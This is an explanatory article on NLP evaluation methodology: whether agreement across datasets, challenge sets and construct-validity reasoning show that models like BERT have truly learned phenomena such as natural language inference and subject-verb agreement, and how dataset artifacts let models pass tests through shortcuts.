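# Agreement across datasets as evidence that a neural model has learned a linguistic phenomenon

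## What does a high score on a language test show?

A neural language model is a computer program that learns regularities of language from large amounts of text by adjusting millions or billions of numbers called weights. Researchers test such a model by collecting sentences or questions with known answers, running the model on them and reporting the share it gets right. Some tests cover a broad task, such as answering questions about a passage. Others target a single phenomenon, meaning one regularity of language, such as number agreement between a subject and its verb (*the key is*, *the keys are*).

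A high score shows that the model gives right answers on that particular test. Researchers usually want to conclude that the model has learned the task or the phenomenon and will handle new cases of it. The score alone does not support this, because test items often contain incidental patterns that let a model find the answers without having learned the phenomenon. One remedy is to test the model on other datasets that target the same phenomenon. How much evidence this adds depends on how the model was trained and where the test items come from.

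### Pre-training, fine-tuning and seeds

Many of the experiments on this question used BERT, a language model from Google. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained it in two stages. The first, pre-training, used about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, without human labels. It consisted of two exercises unrelated to any particular language test. In one, they picked 15% of the words at random, blanked out most of them, and trained the model to restore the originals from the context on both sides. In the other, they trained it to predict whether the second of two passages had followed the first in the source, as it did half the time.

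Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on data for one task. Devlin and colleagues added one output layer to BERT, a classifier that turns the model's internal representation of a text into one of the task's labels. They then adjusted all the weights, including the new layer's, typically over three passes through the labelled examples. This took at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors, which helps explain why so many groups could fine-tune BERT repeatedly and for so many tasks.

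Fine-tuning involves chance because the new layer starts from random weights and the training examples arrive in random order. A seed is the number that fixes these choices, and a run is one complete training of a model with one seed. Two runs can start from the same pre-trained BERT, use the same examples and still end with different weights. Devlin and colleagues found that fine-tuning their larger model was unstable on some small datasets, so they made several runs and kept the one that did best on a held-out development set. A published score can therefore come from one run selected out of several.

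### Natural language inference

The task that recurs most often in this literature is natural language inference (NLI). The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The label for the last case is "neutral". McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, give an example of each label:

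| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Finally she turned back to him. | She turned to him. | Entailment |
| You outwitted me. | You have never outwitted me. | Contradiction |
| okay well i live in Carrollton | I have a house in Carrollton. | Neutral |

Natural language inference (NLI) appealed to researchers because it seemed to isolate sentence meaning. A system that translates or holds a conversation must produce text as well as interpret it, whereas an NLI system only picks one of three labels. To pick correctly in general, it has to handle quantifiers, tense, negation, belief and much else.

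Training a neural network on the task takes many labelled pairs, and the first dataset large enough was the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced its 570,152 pairs, built with about 2,500 crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. Each worker saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true caption, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as one that might be true and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a false one. Four more workers then labelled about a tenth of the pairs afresh, giving each pair five labels. At least three of the five agreed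 for 98% of these pairs, and all five agreed for 58%.

Photo captions describe concrete scenes in short, simple sentences. To cover a wider range of language, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, applied nearly the same method to ten genres of American English, including fiction, government documents, travel guides and telephone conversations. The resulting Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MultiNLI, or MNLI) has about 433,000 pairs. Its training portion covers only five of the genres. The test items are split into a "matched" half from those five genres and a "mismatched" half from the other five.

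The best model that Williams and colleagues tried scored 72.3% on the matched half. A year later the larger version of BERT reached 86.7%. Scores have risen little since then. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) reports 87.8% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close successor of BERT. It also reports 88.9% and 89.3% for two recent large language models, Qwen3.8-27B and OLMo 3 32B, which received only an instruction in the prompt. When Williams and colleagues checked their data, an individual annotator's label matched the majority label 88.7% of the time, so by this measure models do MNLI about as well as the people who labelled it.

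### Training and test items from the same source

Most high scores on language tests come from a procedure that *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) describes as the norm for decades. Researchers collect one dataset, split it at random, train on one part and test on the other. The split guards against plain memorisation, since the model has not seen the test items before. It measures in-distribution generalisation, which is performance on new items drawn in the same way as the training data. It provides no information about out-of-distribution generalisation, which is performance on items drawn in a different way.

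This routine is weak because the training and test parts inherit the same peculiarities. Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, traces one of them to the habits of crowd workers. A worker who needs a sentence that contradicts "the man is sleeping" can simply insert "not", but has much less reason to use the word when writing an entailed sentence. Across hundreds of thousands of pairs, "not" in the hypothesis becomes a good predictor of the label "contradiction" in both parts. A model that has learned this pattern will score higher on the test, but it will get "the man is awake" and "the man is not sleeping" wrong, because there the premise entails the hypothesis.

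Patterns like these, which predict the right answer in one dataset but are not part of the task, are called dataset artifacts. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) links them to how the instructions frame the workers' job, and shows several in one SNLI item. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the worker wrote the contradiction by adding "not" and the neutral sentence by adding a purpose, that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family. MNLI's mismatched half offers only partial protection against artifacts. Its premises come from different genres, but its hypotheses come from the same pool of workers following much the same instructions, so their habits can carry over.

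An artifact is a property of the data that makes it possible for a model to learn a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the usual data and wrong ones when the pattern it relies on is absent or reversed. Whether a given model has learned the shortcut has to be tested separately.

As a toy example, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller, so at least three rules fit the data: going by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but any of these rules would produce that result. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes to other positions, its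 performance fell to chance, because it had learned to go by position. Nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over position, even though people expect shape to be the rule.

### Two rules with nearly the same score

Subject-verb agreement in English is an example from real language. The correct rule is that the verb agrees in number with its subject. A simpler rule is that the verb agrees with the nearest noun before it. Both rules give "are" in "The keys are on the table", because the nearest noun is the subject. They also give the same answer in "The keys to the cabinets are on the table", because the intervening noun is plural too. They differ on "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where the nearest-noun rule produces "is". Linguists use the term "attractor" for a noun like "cabinet" that stands between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number.

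Suppose, with figures invented for the purpose, that a test has 1,000 sentences and that 50 of them, or 5%, contain an attractor next to the verb. The nearest-noun rule gets the other 950 right and scores 95%. In general, if *a* is a model's accuracy on ordinary sentences and *b* its accuracy on sentences with attractors, the overall score is

0.95 × *a* + 0.05 × *b*.

If the nearest-noun rule and the subject rule give the same answer on 95% of a test's sentences, a model that always follows the nearest-noun rule gets those sentences right and the other 5% wrong. A model that follows the subject rule but makes random errors on one sentence in twenty also scores about 95%, and it is nearly always right on the sentences where the rules differ. A model that is already perfect on the sentences where the rules agree can gain only five points by switching from the nearest-noun rule to the subject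 rule.

The invented 5% is close to the real proportion. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) uses about 1.35 million agreement problems taken from Wikipedia. *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better* (Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues, 2018) reports attractor counts for a version of this dataset with 1,211,080 test sentences, of which 94.7% had no attractors and 5.3% had one or more. In that version, the nouns between subject and verb are either all singular or all plural, so the nearest-noun rule fails on the 5.3% and would score about 94.7% overall.

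Linzen and colleagues showed how little the overall error rate reveals. They trained an LSTM, a network that processes a sentence word by word, to predict whether the coming verb would be singular or plural. It erred on 0.83% of all sentences. They also trained a version that received only the common nouns of each sentence, in order. This removed most clues to sentence structure, yet the network still erred on only 4.2% of sentences. The gap was far wider when the last noun before the verb was an attractor. The full network erred on about 6% of those sentences and the nouns-only version on 46.4%.

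Their results for an ordinary language model, trained only to predict the next word, were worse. It chose the wrong verb form in 6.78% of all sentences, but with four attractors its error rate was 70%, according to Jia's (2019) Stanford reading-group post on this work. Random guessing would give 50%. Kuncoro and colleagues later reduced the four-attractor error rate to 13.8% with a larger and better-tuned LSTM, so the architecture itself was not the cause of the failure. They also noticed that the subject is the first noun in around 80% of the sentences with several attractors. A model could therefore do well on sentences that expose one wrong rule by following another, "agree with the first noun", and their control experiments indicated that LSTMs benefited from this coincidence.

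Real models do pass through a stage of following something like the nearest-noun rule. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, tracked small language models through training, with ten seeds for each model size, and scored each type of sentence separately. At first the models preferred "is", the more frequent word, to "are" almost regardless of the subject. Then they began to follow the preceding noun. Accuracy rose sharply for plural subjects with no attractor and fell sharply for singular subjects followed by a plural noun. It improved on every type only later. The average over all sentences mostly rose gradually and did not reveal that accuracy on one type had collapsed.

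### Challenge sets, and what it means to have learned a phenomenon

If the informative sentences are rare, a test builder can collect or write them on purpose. A challenge set is a test set built around one phenomenon, usually so that known shortcuts fail. For a model fine-tuned on an ordinary dataset, it is normally an out-of-distribution test. HANS, for example, is a challenge set for NLI models that ignore sentence structure. Many tests of grammar use minimal pairs, which are two sentences with a single difference that makes one grammatical and the other ungrammatical. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), a survey, traces challenge sets to the "test suites" of the 1990s. Their builders valued systematic coverage and control over the data, whereas ordinary test collections offered natural frequencies. Handwritten sets typically have hundreds of items, while automatic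 methods can produce more than a million, though the items are somewhat less natural. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (Li, 2022) argues that linguistic theory helps researchers control for biases in the items because it describes in detail which sentences are grammatical.

Whether a poor result on a challenge set matters depends on the purpose, as the survey also notes. Someone who needs a tool for everyday text may be content with a model that gets 95% of verbs right for whatever reason. The claim that a model has learned a phenomenon is more demanding. It means that the model's behaviour follows the rule wherever the rule applies, including in rare sentences where simpler rules would give a different answer. It does not imply that the model understands the sentences or is conscious of anything. According to Hupkes and colleagues, much of the research on generalisation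 similarly presupposes that a model which has truly learned a task should be able to carry it out in settings unlike its training.

Applied strictly, the standard would exclude people, who also produce and overlook errors like "the key to the cabinets are". It is more useful to look at where the errors occur. Errors spread evenly across all sentences are compatible with the right rule, while errors concentrated in attractor sentences suggest that the nearest noun is influencing the verb. Recent models still show this influence. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) reports that every model in its comparison got basic agreement right. But after a singular subject, the models gave an incorrect plural verb a markedly higher probability when a plural noun came between the subject and the verb. Human readers show a similar effect.

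## Why would agreement across datasets be evidence of learning?

An NLI model that predicts "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "not" scores higher on SNLI because of this shortcut. The shortcut doesn't help on a second dataset where "not" is equally common under all three labels, so the model's score should fall. A model that determines how the two sentences are related would not do worse for this reason. High scores on both datasets are therefore likely if the model has learned the task, and unlikely if it depends on the shortcut.

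The inference holds only if the second dataset is free of the first one's artifact and still poses the same task. If both datasets contain the artifact, a model can succeed on both by using the same shortcut. A model that learned the original task can also fail on the second dataset if the task is different.

### An early test on photographs

Both difficulties appear in an early cross-dataset experiment from machine learning. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) compared collections of photographs that researchers used to train and test object-recognition programs. For a game they called Name That Dataset, they trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on 1,000 images from each of twelve collections to tell which collection an image came from. On new images it was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. Some of this success was unsurprising,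 since certain collections had more city streets and others more landscapes. So they repeated the exercise with cropped pictures of cars from five collections, and the classifier still got 61% right, against 20% for guessing. One collection tended to show side views, for example, and another racing cars.

They then trained a car classifier on each of six collections and tested every classifier on all six. They measured average precision, which reaches 100 when a classifier ranks every picture with a car above every picture without one. The classifiers averaged 53.4 on new pictures from their own collection and 27.5 on the other five, a drop of 48%. The classifier trained on Caltech-101 fell from 96.9 on its own collection to an average of 26.7 on the others, while the one trained on PASCAL fell only from 35.2 to 32.6. The classifier with the higher score on its own collection therefore had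 the lower average on the others.

Raw scores from different datasets are hard to compare, however, because some datasets are easier. When Torralba and Efros trained classifiers to find people instead of cars, the ImageNet classifier scored 20.7 on ImageNet and averaged 33.9 on the other datasets, mainly because it did very well on two collections of easy pictures. It is fairer to test all the classifiers on the same collection and see whether the one trained on that collection has an advantage. For cars, the classifier trained on the same collection beat all the others on five of the six collections.

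The cause of such a drop is less clear. The learning method may be at fault, since a better one might have ignored the incidental features of each collection. The data may also be at fault. As Torralba and Efros pointed out, if every "car" in a dataset is the rear view of a racing car, no reasonable program could infer that a family saloon seen from the side is a car too. People who label images may also apply the same word differently. Similarly, two NLI datasets may use different criteria to separate "neutral" from "contradiction". A model that fails on the second dataset may have learned a shortcut, or it may have correctly learned the first dataset's version of the task.

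### Three findings called agreement

Researchers use "agreement across datasets" for several findings that support different conclusions. The most direct is that one model passes every dataset. This is evidence about that model, and its strength depends on the pass mark and on whether any single shortcut could have passed them all. As the attractor example showed, a model that always makes the verb agree with the nearest noun can score about 95% on many subject-verb agreement datasets if attractors are rare in each.

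A model can also show the same strengths and weaknesses on each dataset. Suppose it gets 99% of ordinary sentences and 60% of attractor sentences right in text from Wikipedia, and 98% and 58% in sentences made from templates. The similar scores suggest that the model handles subject-verb agreement the same way in both datasets, and that its trouble with attractors isn't specific to one of them. They don't suggest that it handles agreement correctly, since a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun would also score similarly on both. In that case, the similarity would help researchers identify the shortcut.

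Finally, several datasets can rank a group of models alike. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) use the term "convergent validity" in this sense: two benchmarks (datasets with scoring rules, used to compare models) that test the same skill should lead to similar conclusions about which models are better at it. Such agreement is evidence about the datasets. It suggests that their scores depend on some property on which the models differ, but it doesn't establish that any model has learned the phenomenon. Three models that score 40%, 50% and 60% on one dataset and 45%, 55% and 65% on another rank in the same order, though none of them is good. If instead every model scores between 98% and 99% on both datasets, the order may be little more than chance, so the two rankings could be quite different even though all the models do well on both.

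### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists have long compared tests by how each one ranks a group of test-takers. They needed a way to evaluate tests of attributes such as anxiety or intelligence, which nobody can observe directly and which have no accepted standard measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called such an attribute a construct and asked what would show that a test measures it.

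Cronbach and Meehl invented an example in which students' scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when they learn that they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly, and 0 that they have no linear relation.) The test may measure proneness to anxiety, but it may equally measure academic ambition, since ambitious students also mind failing. Other kinds of evidence can settle this, though more data on sweating and exams would not. The scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense each student is, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety explains this whole pattern better than ambition does. Cronbach and Meehl concluded that successful predictions about very different behaviours support a test more than predictions about similar ones, because a rival explanation would have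 to account for all the different behaviours.

Ambition corresponds to a shortcut here, since it explains the first result but not the others. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this reasoning into a procedure. They argued that every test combines a trait with a method, such as a questionnaire or ratings by classmates, and that scores reflect both. Scores on two questionnaires may correlate because both measure the same trait or because some people tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire. To separate these explanations, a researcher measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and tabulates the correlations between all the tests.

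Campbell and Fiske illustrated the table with made-up figures for three traits and three methods. These are four of the correlations for the test that measures trait A by method 1:

| Compared with | What the two tests share | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The same trait by the same method | Trait and method | 0.89 |
| Trait A by method 2 | Trait only | 0.57 |
| Trait B by method 1 | Method only | 0.51 |
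| Trait B by method 2 | Neither | 0.22 |

The 0.57 is evidence of convergent validity, which means that tests meant to measure the same thing agree. Discriminant validity means that tests meant to measure different things agree less than tests of the same thing do. It requires the 0.57 to exceed the 0.22 and also the 0.51, which is the stricter requirement. The gap between 0.51 and 0.22 indicates how much agreement comes from using the same method. Researchers can also check whether the traits relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method they use.

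When Campbell and Fiske applied these checks to published data, few tests did well. In one study from the 1930s, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. In another study, three parts of a social intelligence test correlated with one another at between 0.23 and 0.31. Each part correlated at least as strongly with the part of an ordinary mental test that used the same kind of task, such as memory or vocabulary, so there was little evidence that the social intelligence test measured anything separate.

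For Campbell and Fiske, agreement between very similar tests shows reliability, agreement between very different tests shows validity, and the two lie on a continuum. A random split of one dataset into training and test parts is near the reliability end. MNLI's mismatched half, which has new genres but the same pool of workers, is a little closer to validity. A dataset with different authors, instructions and sentence types is closer still.

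In language testing, the phenomenon corresponds to the trait, and the way of making and scoring the items corresponds to the method. A researcher could test many models on grammatical agreement and negation, using both sentences from real texts and sentences from templates for each. If the models' rankings are more similar across the two template sets than across the two grammatical agreement sets, the format is influencing the scores more than the phenomenon is. This is a real danger, since Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared concept did.

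*Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defends the logic of the original matrix but describes its weaknesses. The matrix uses raw correlations, which measurement error distorts, and offers no formal test of whether one correlation is reliably larger than another. What counts as a method also depends on the researcher's purpose. The tendency to agree with any statement is a nuisance in a test of anxiety, but another researcher may want to measure that tendency itself. Language models raise a further problem that Campbell and Fiske noted for people. If the test-takers hardly differ in an ability, correlations between tests of it will be low even when the tests are good.

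### How much is another pass worth?

The value of different kinds of evidence can be worked out with Bayes' rule, here with figures invented for the purpose. Suppose a model either follows the right rule or uses a shortcut, and that both are equally likely before any testing. If it follows the rule, it has a 0.9 chance of passing an ordinary dataset, since even a good model can stumble on odd items or wrong labels. If it uses the shortcut, it has a 0.6 chance, because the dataset contains the artifact that the shortcut needs. After a pass,

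new odds = old odds × (chance of a pass with the rule ÷ chance of a pass with the shortcut).

The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, so one pass moves the odds from 1:1 to 1.5:1, which is a probability of 60%. If the model passes three datasets with unrelated artifacts, each pass multiplies the odds by 1.5, bringing them to 3.375:1, or 77%.

Now suppose that all three datasets share one artifact, and that a model which passes one always passes the others. The first pass still raises the probability to 60%. The other two passes don't raise it further, because they were certain to follow whether the model had learned the rule or the shortcut.

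Passing a challenge set is stronger evidence because its builder has removed or reversed the artifact. Suppose a model that relies on the shortcut now passes only 5% of the time, while a model that has learned the rule still passes 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.05 = 18, so a single pass raises the probability that the model has learned the rule from 50% to about 95%.

| Evidence | Odds that the model has the rule | Probability |
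|---|---|---|
| No test | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| One ordinary dataset | 1.5 : 1 | 60% |
| Three datasets with a shared artifact | 1.5 : 1 | 60% |
| Three datasets with unrelated artifacts | 3.4 : 1 | 77% |
| One challenge set | 18 : 1 | 95% |

A model would have to pass eight ordinary datasets with unrelated artifacts to provide as much evidence as passing the one challenge set. The number of datasets therefore matters less than whether their artifacts are independent and whether at least one dataset makes the shortcut fail. Three real datasets usually fall somewhere between the shared and independent cases. Datasets that share source texts, instructions or a pool of workers are probably closer to the shared case.

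The 95% figure assumes that there is only one possible shortcut. Suppose the initial 50% for "uses a shortcut" is instead split equally between the nearest-noun rule, which passes the challenge set 5% of the time, and another rule, which passes it 80% of the time. A pass then raises the probability that the model has learned the right rule only to 68%. A second shortcut is a realistic possibility, since Kuncoro and colleagues found that "agree with the first noun" works in most sentences with several attractors. A second challenge set aimed at the first-noun rule would be a better test of whether the model has learned the right rule than another set aimed at the nearest-noun rule.

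The same calculation applies to failures. With the original figures, a model that fails the challenge set has about a 10% probability of having the rule. But challenge sets often contain unusual sentences, which a model might get wrong even if it has learned the phenomenon. These sentences weaken the evidence from a failure much more than the evidence from a pass. If a model that has the rule passes only half the time, a failure leaves the probability at 34%, while a pass still raises it to 91%.

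### What if the ability is several abilities?

The reasoning so far assumes that the datasets target one thing. Some concepts may consist of separate skills, so there would be no reason to expect tests of them to agree. Desai and colleagues raise this objection to their own method with the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. The score adds up ratings of five signs, including heart rate and muscle tone. The total can be useful even if the signs don't correlate with one another, so a weak correlation between two of them would not mean that either was a bad measure.

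Labels for language abilities can be just as broad. Diddee and colleagues found two benchmark items that both matched the description "solving puzzles". In one, the model is given a description of a row of coloured objects and must count those to the right of a pencil that are not gold. The other is a beginner's request for help with a crossword. A model could be good at one and poor at the other even if neither item is defective. They also traced reversed rankings to changes in scoring and to differences between recalling a concept and applying it in context.

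The objection that two tests may measure different skills is old. Campbell and Fiske listed it among the possible reasons why two measures of a trait fail to agree, along with one or both measures being bad. Cronbach and Meehl likewise allowed a researcher to respond to a failed prediction by splitting a concept, such as dividing anxiety into types, but they required new data to test the revised concept. Without that requirement, a researcher could explain away any disagreement by declaring afterwards that the two tests measured different skills.

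*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) tries to answer the objection by asking researchers to state in advance how a language model's abilities should relate. They would do this with what Cronbach and Meehl called a "nomological network", a theory that specifies how constructs relate to one another and to observable things. Researchers would first divide a broad ability such as reasoning into narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or completing a syllogism. Two independently built tests of the same narrow task should correlate strongly. The broad ability is then a weighted average of the tasks, and the theory predicts how it relates to other abilities. Freiesleben illustrates this with a theory of human cognition, in which reasoning should correlate with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence.

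This makes disagreement informative, since the theory implies which tests should agree, but disagreement alone doesn't show whether the benchmark or the theory needs revising. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because methods for validating benchmarks are still immature, but accepts that the theory may be wrong instead. A theory of human abilities could well be wrong about language models, which may not share those abilities. Even a good fit between theory and scores would not prove the theory.

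Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, takes a statistical approach. If two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath, both measure mathematical ability, they should agree with each other more than either does with a history quiz. The simplest model of this idea is

*x* = *Lf* + *e*,

where *x* is the list of one model's benchmark scores, *f* its underlying abilities, *L* a table of how strongly each score depends on each ability, and *e* error. Both mathematics benchmarks should depend on the same ability, and the history quiz should depend on it less.

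However, larger language models tend to be better at nearly everything, so in a group of mixed sizes, a mathematics test and a history test will rank the models in a similar order even if the two abilities are separate. Height and arithmetic scores would correlate for a similar reason in a school with pupils aged six to sixteen. Kearns found that the standard statistical model tends to extract a dominant "ability" that is largely a stand-in for size. In the proposed alternative, size influences the abilities, which influence the scores. This version fitted results from a public leaderboard of open models better than the standard one. On benchmarks left out of the fitting, it also predicted scores better than a method based on how performance grows with size.

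It is often easier to justify grouping test cases together for a grammatical phenomenon than for "reasoning", because grammars describe which sentences a rule covers. The English agreement rule applies whether a prepositional phrase or a relative clause separates the subject from its verb. If a model passes a dataset of one kind and fails a dataset of the other, it may be accurate to say that the two are separate skills for that model, but this would mean that the model has not learned the general rule.

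## How can a model pass a test without doing the task?

An NLI label describes how two sentences relate, so a program that reads only the hypothesis should do little better than guess. In 2018 two research groups tested this by training classifiers on the hypotheses alone. The classifiers still got about two thirds of the labels right on SNLI.

A partial-input baseline is a model trained and tested with part of the input missing. In NLI, a hypothesis-only baseline gets the hypothesis without the premise. If it scores well above chance, the hypotheses must contain cues to the labels. Researchers can also give a normally trained model complete but altered inputs to test whether it depends on such cues.

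### How labels leak into the hypothesis

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* used fastText, a simple classifier that labels a text by its words and pairs of neighbouring words. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, where always giving the most common label scores 34.3%. On MNLI it scored 53.9% on the matched half and 52.3% on the mismatched half, where always giving the most common label scores about 35%. The small gap between the halves suggests that the workers' habits carried over to the new genres.

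Certain words in the hypotheses helped predict the label. Contradictions tended to contain "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". "Sleeping" and "cat" were also signs of contradiction, "sleeping" because it conflicts with almost any activity in a photo, and "cat" probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Neutral hypotheses added details that the premise left open, with words such as "tall", "sad", "popular" and "because". Entailed hypotheses used more general words, such as "animal" for a dog, "instrument" for a guitar and "outdoors" for a beach. The sample caption in the workers' instructions, "There are animals outdoors", may have primed the workers to do this. Length also helped predict the label. About half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailed.

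Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on the hypotheses of ten datasets. It beat the most common label on six of them. These are five of the results:

| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers wrote them | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| SPR | Templates filled from linguistic annotations | 86.6% | 65.4% |
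| FN+ | Word substitutions in the premise | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| SICK | Rules that rewrote existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| DPR | The premise with a noun in place of a pronoun | 50.0% | 50.0% |

In SNLI, Poliak and colleagues found that all 52 uses of "Nobody" were in contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 uses of "sleeping". FN+ had few giveaway words, but the way it was built left a different cue. Its builders made hypotheses that did not follow by swapping in a word that was not a paraphrase, which could turn "That is the way the system works" into "That is the road the system works". Poliak and colleagues read samples of 50 hypotheses and found that 88% of those the network correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labelled as not entailed. A model could therefore do fairly well by treating bad grammar as a sign of non-entailment.

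SPR is harder to judge. Its templates produced hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient", which is true, and "The campaign was sentient", which is false, and the network got both right without seeing the premise. Poliak and colleagues regard this as a different kind of bias, since knowing that experts are sentient is part of understanding language. Even so, such items do not test inference from the premise.

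Hypotheses written by language models instead of crowd workers contain similar clues to the label. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) used GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral 7b to write new hypotheses for part of SNLI. BERT classifiers that saw only these hypotheses scored between 86% and 96%. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports that the language models used much the same strategies as the workers.

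Filtering out the easy items does not reliably help. If a builder deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains only in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a cue for those labels. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* therefore recommends balancing such words across the labels. It also reports that three strong NLI models of the time scored between 92% and 94% on the SNLI items that fastText had got right ("easy") and between 69% and 73% on those it had got wrong ("hard"). The gap is consistent with heavy use of artifacts, but the hard items may also be harder for other reasons, and the models still scored far above chance on them.

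### Adding a sentence that should change nothing

SQuAD is a dataset of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, in which every answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) altered SQuAD paragraphs by adding a sentence that shares many words with the question but does not answer it. A reader who understands the paragraph can ignore the added sentence, but a program that matches words may take its answer from it.

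They built the sentences in four steps, which they illustrate with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?":

1. A program replaced key words in the question with related ones or opposites, so that "ABC" became "NBC" and "domestic" became "foreign".
2. It picked a false answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park".
3. It combined the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
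4. Crowd workers corrected the grammar and discarded any sentence that conflicted with the true answer.

Jia and Liang added the new sentence to the end of the paragraph. When several versions remained, they kept the one that produced the model's worst answer. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer and reaches 100 for a perfect match. Across sixteen published models, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

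People's scores fell too, from 92.6 to 79.5. Much of that drop came from the procedure, which kept the worst result out of as many as five and so also counted ordinary mistakes. The fairer comparison uses one added sentence chosen at random. In that test, people scored 89.2, a loss of 3.4 points, while the sixteen models averaged about 47, a loss of almost 29.

The experiment does not identify the rule that each model followed. The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* gives a possible rule, which is to answer with the first proper name in the last sentence if the question contains "what" and "name". The article takes its title from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its handler's unintended signals. It recommends other alterations, such as shuffling the words or replacing the nouns at random. If the task should depend on word order or content words but the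 score hardly changes when they are altered, the dataset contains some other cue.

### An argument test with a giveaway word

The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task gives the model a claim, a reason and two possible background assumptions, called warrants. The model must choose the warrant that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all redirect to it.

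*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the test, reported poor results from simple neural models and concluded that models could not solve it by looking at words or phrases. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) fine-tuned BERT and got 77%, about three points below people without training in the task. This was the best of 20 runs with different random seeds. The median was 71.2%, and five runs failed to train properly.

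Niven and Kao doubted that BERT had the necessary knowledge of the world, so they looked for cues in the warrants. In 64% of items, only one of the two warrants contained "not", and the warrant with "not" was correct 61% of the time. In the test portion, this cue was right only 52% of the time, so BERT must have used others as well. When Niven and Kao trained BERT on the warrants without the claims or reasons, its best run still reached 71% accuracy.

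They attribute the remaining six points to cues in the claims and reasons, but they got this by adding up gains between the best runs of different set-ups, and the median runs in those set-ups did worse than with the warrants alone. Their balanced test set is better evidence. For each item, they added a copy with the opposite claim, which made the other warrant correct. In the Google example, the copy claims that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, so the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google.

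This makes every warrant correct once and wrong once. A model that chooses by the wording of the warrants picks the same one both times and scores exactly 50%. BERT, trained on the original items, had a median score of 50.5% and a best run of 53.3%. Niven and Kao concluded that it had learned nothing about argument comprehension. This conclusion applies to BERT fine-tuned on 1,210 flawed examples, and better data might have taught it more.

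### When is a word too informative?

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) starts from a strict standard for how unevenly a word must be distributed across labels to count as an artifact. Film reviews that contain "amazing" are usually positive, and a program that only has to sort reviews can reasonably use the word. A competent reader, however, knows that it also occurs in negated and sarcastic sentences. The paper defines a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, such as the presence of one word, provides information about the label. With three equally common labels, each word should appear with each label a third of the time.

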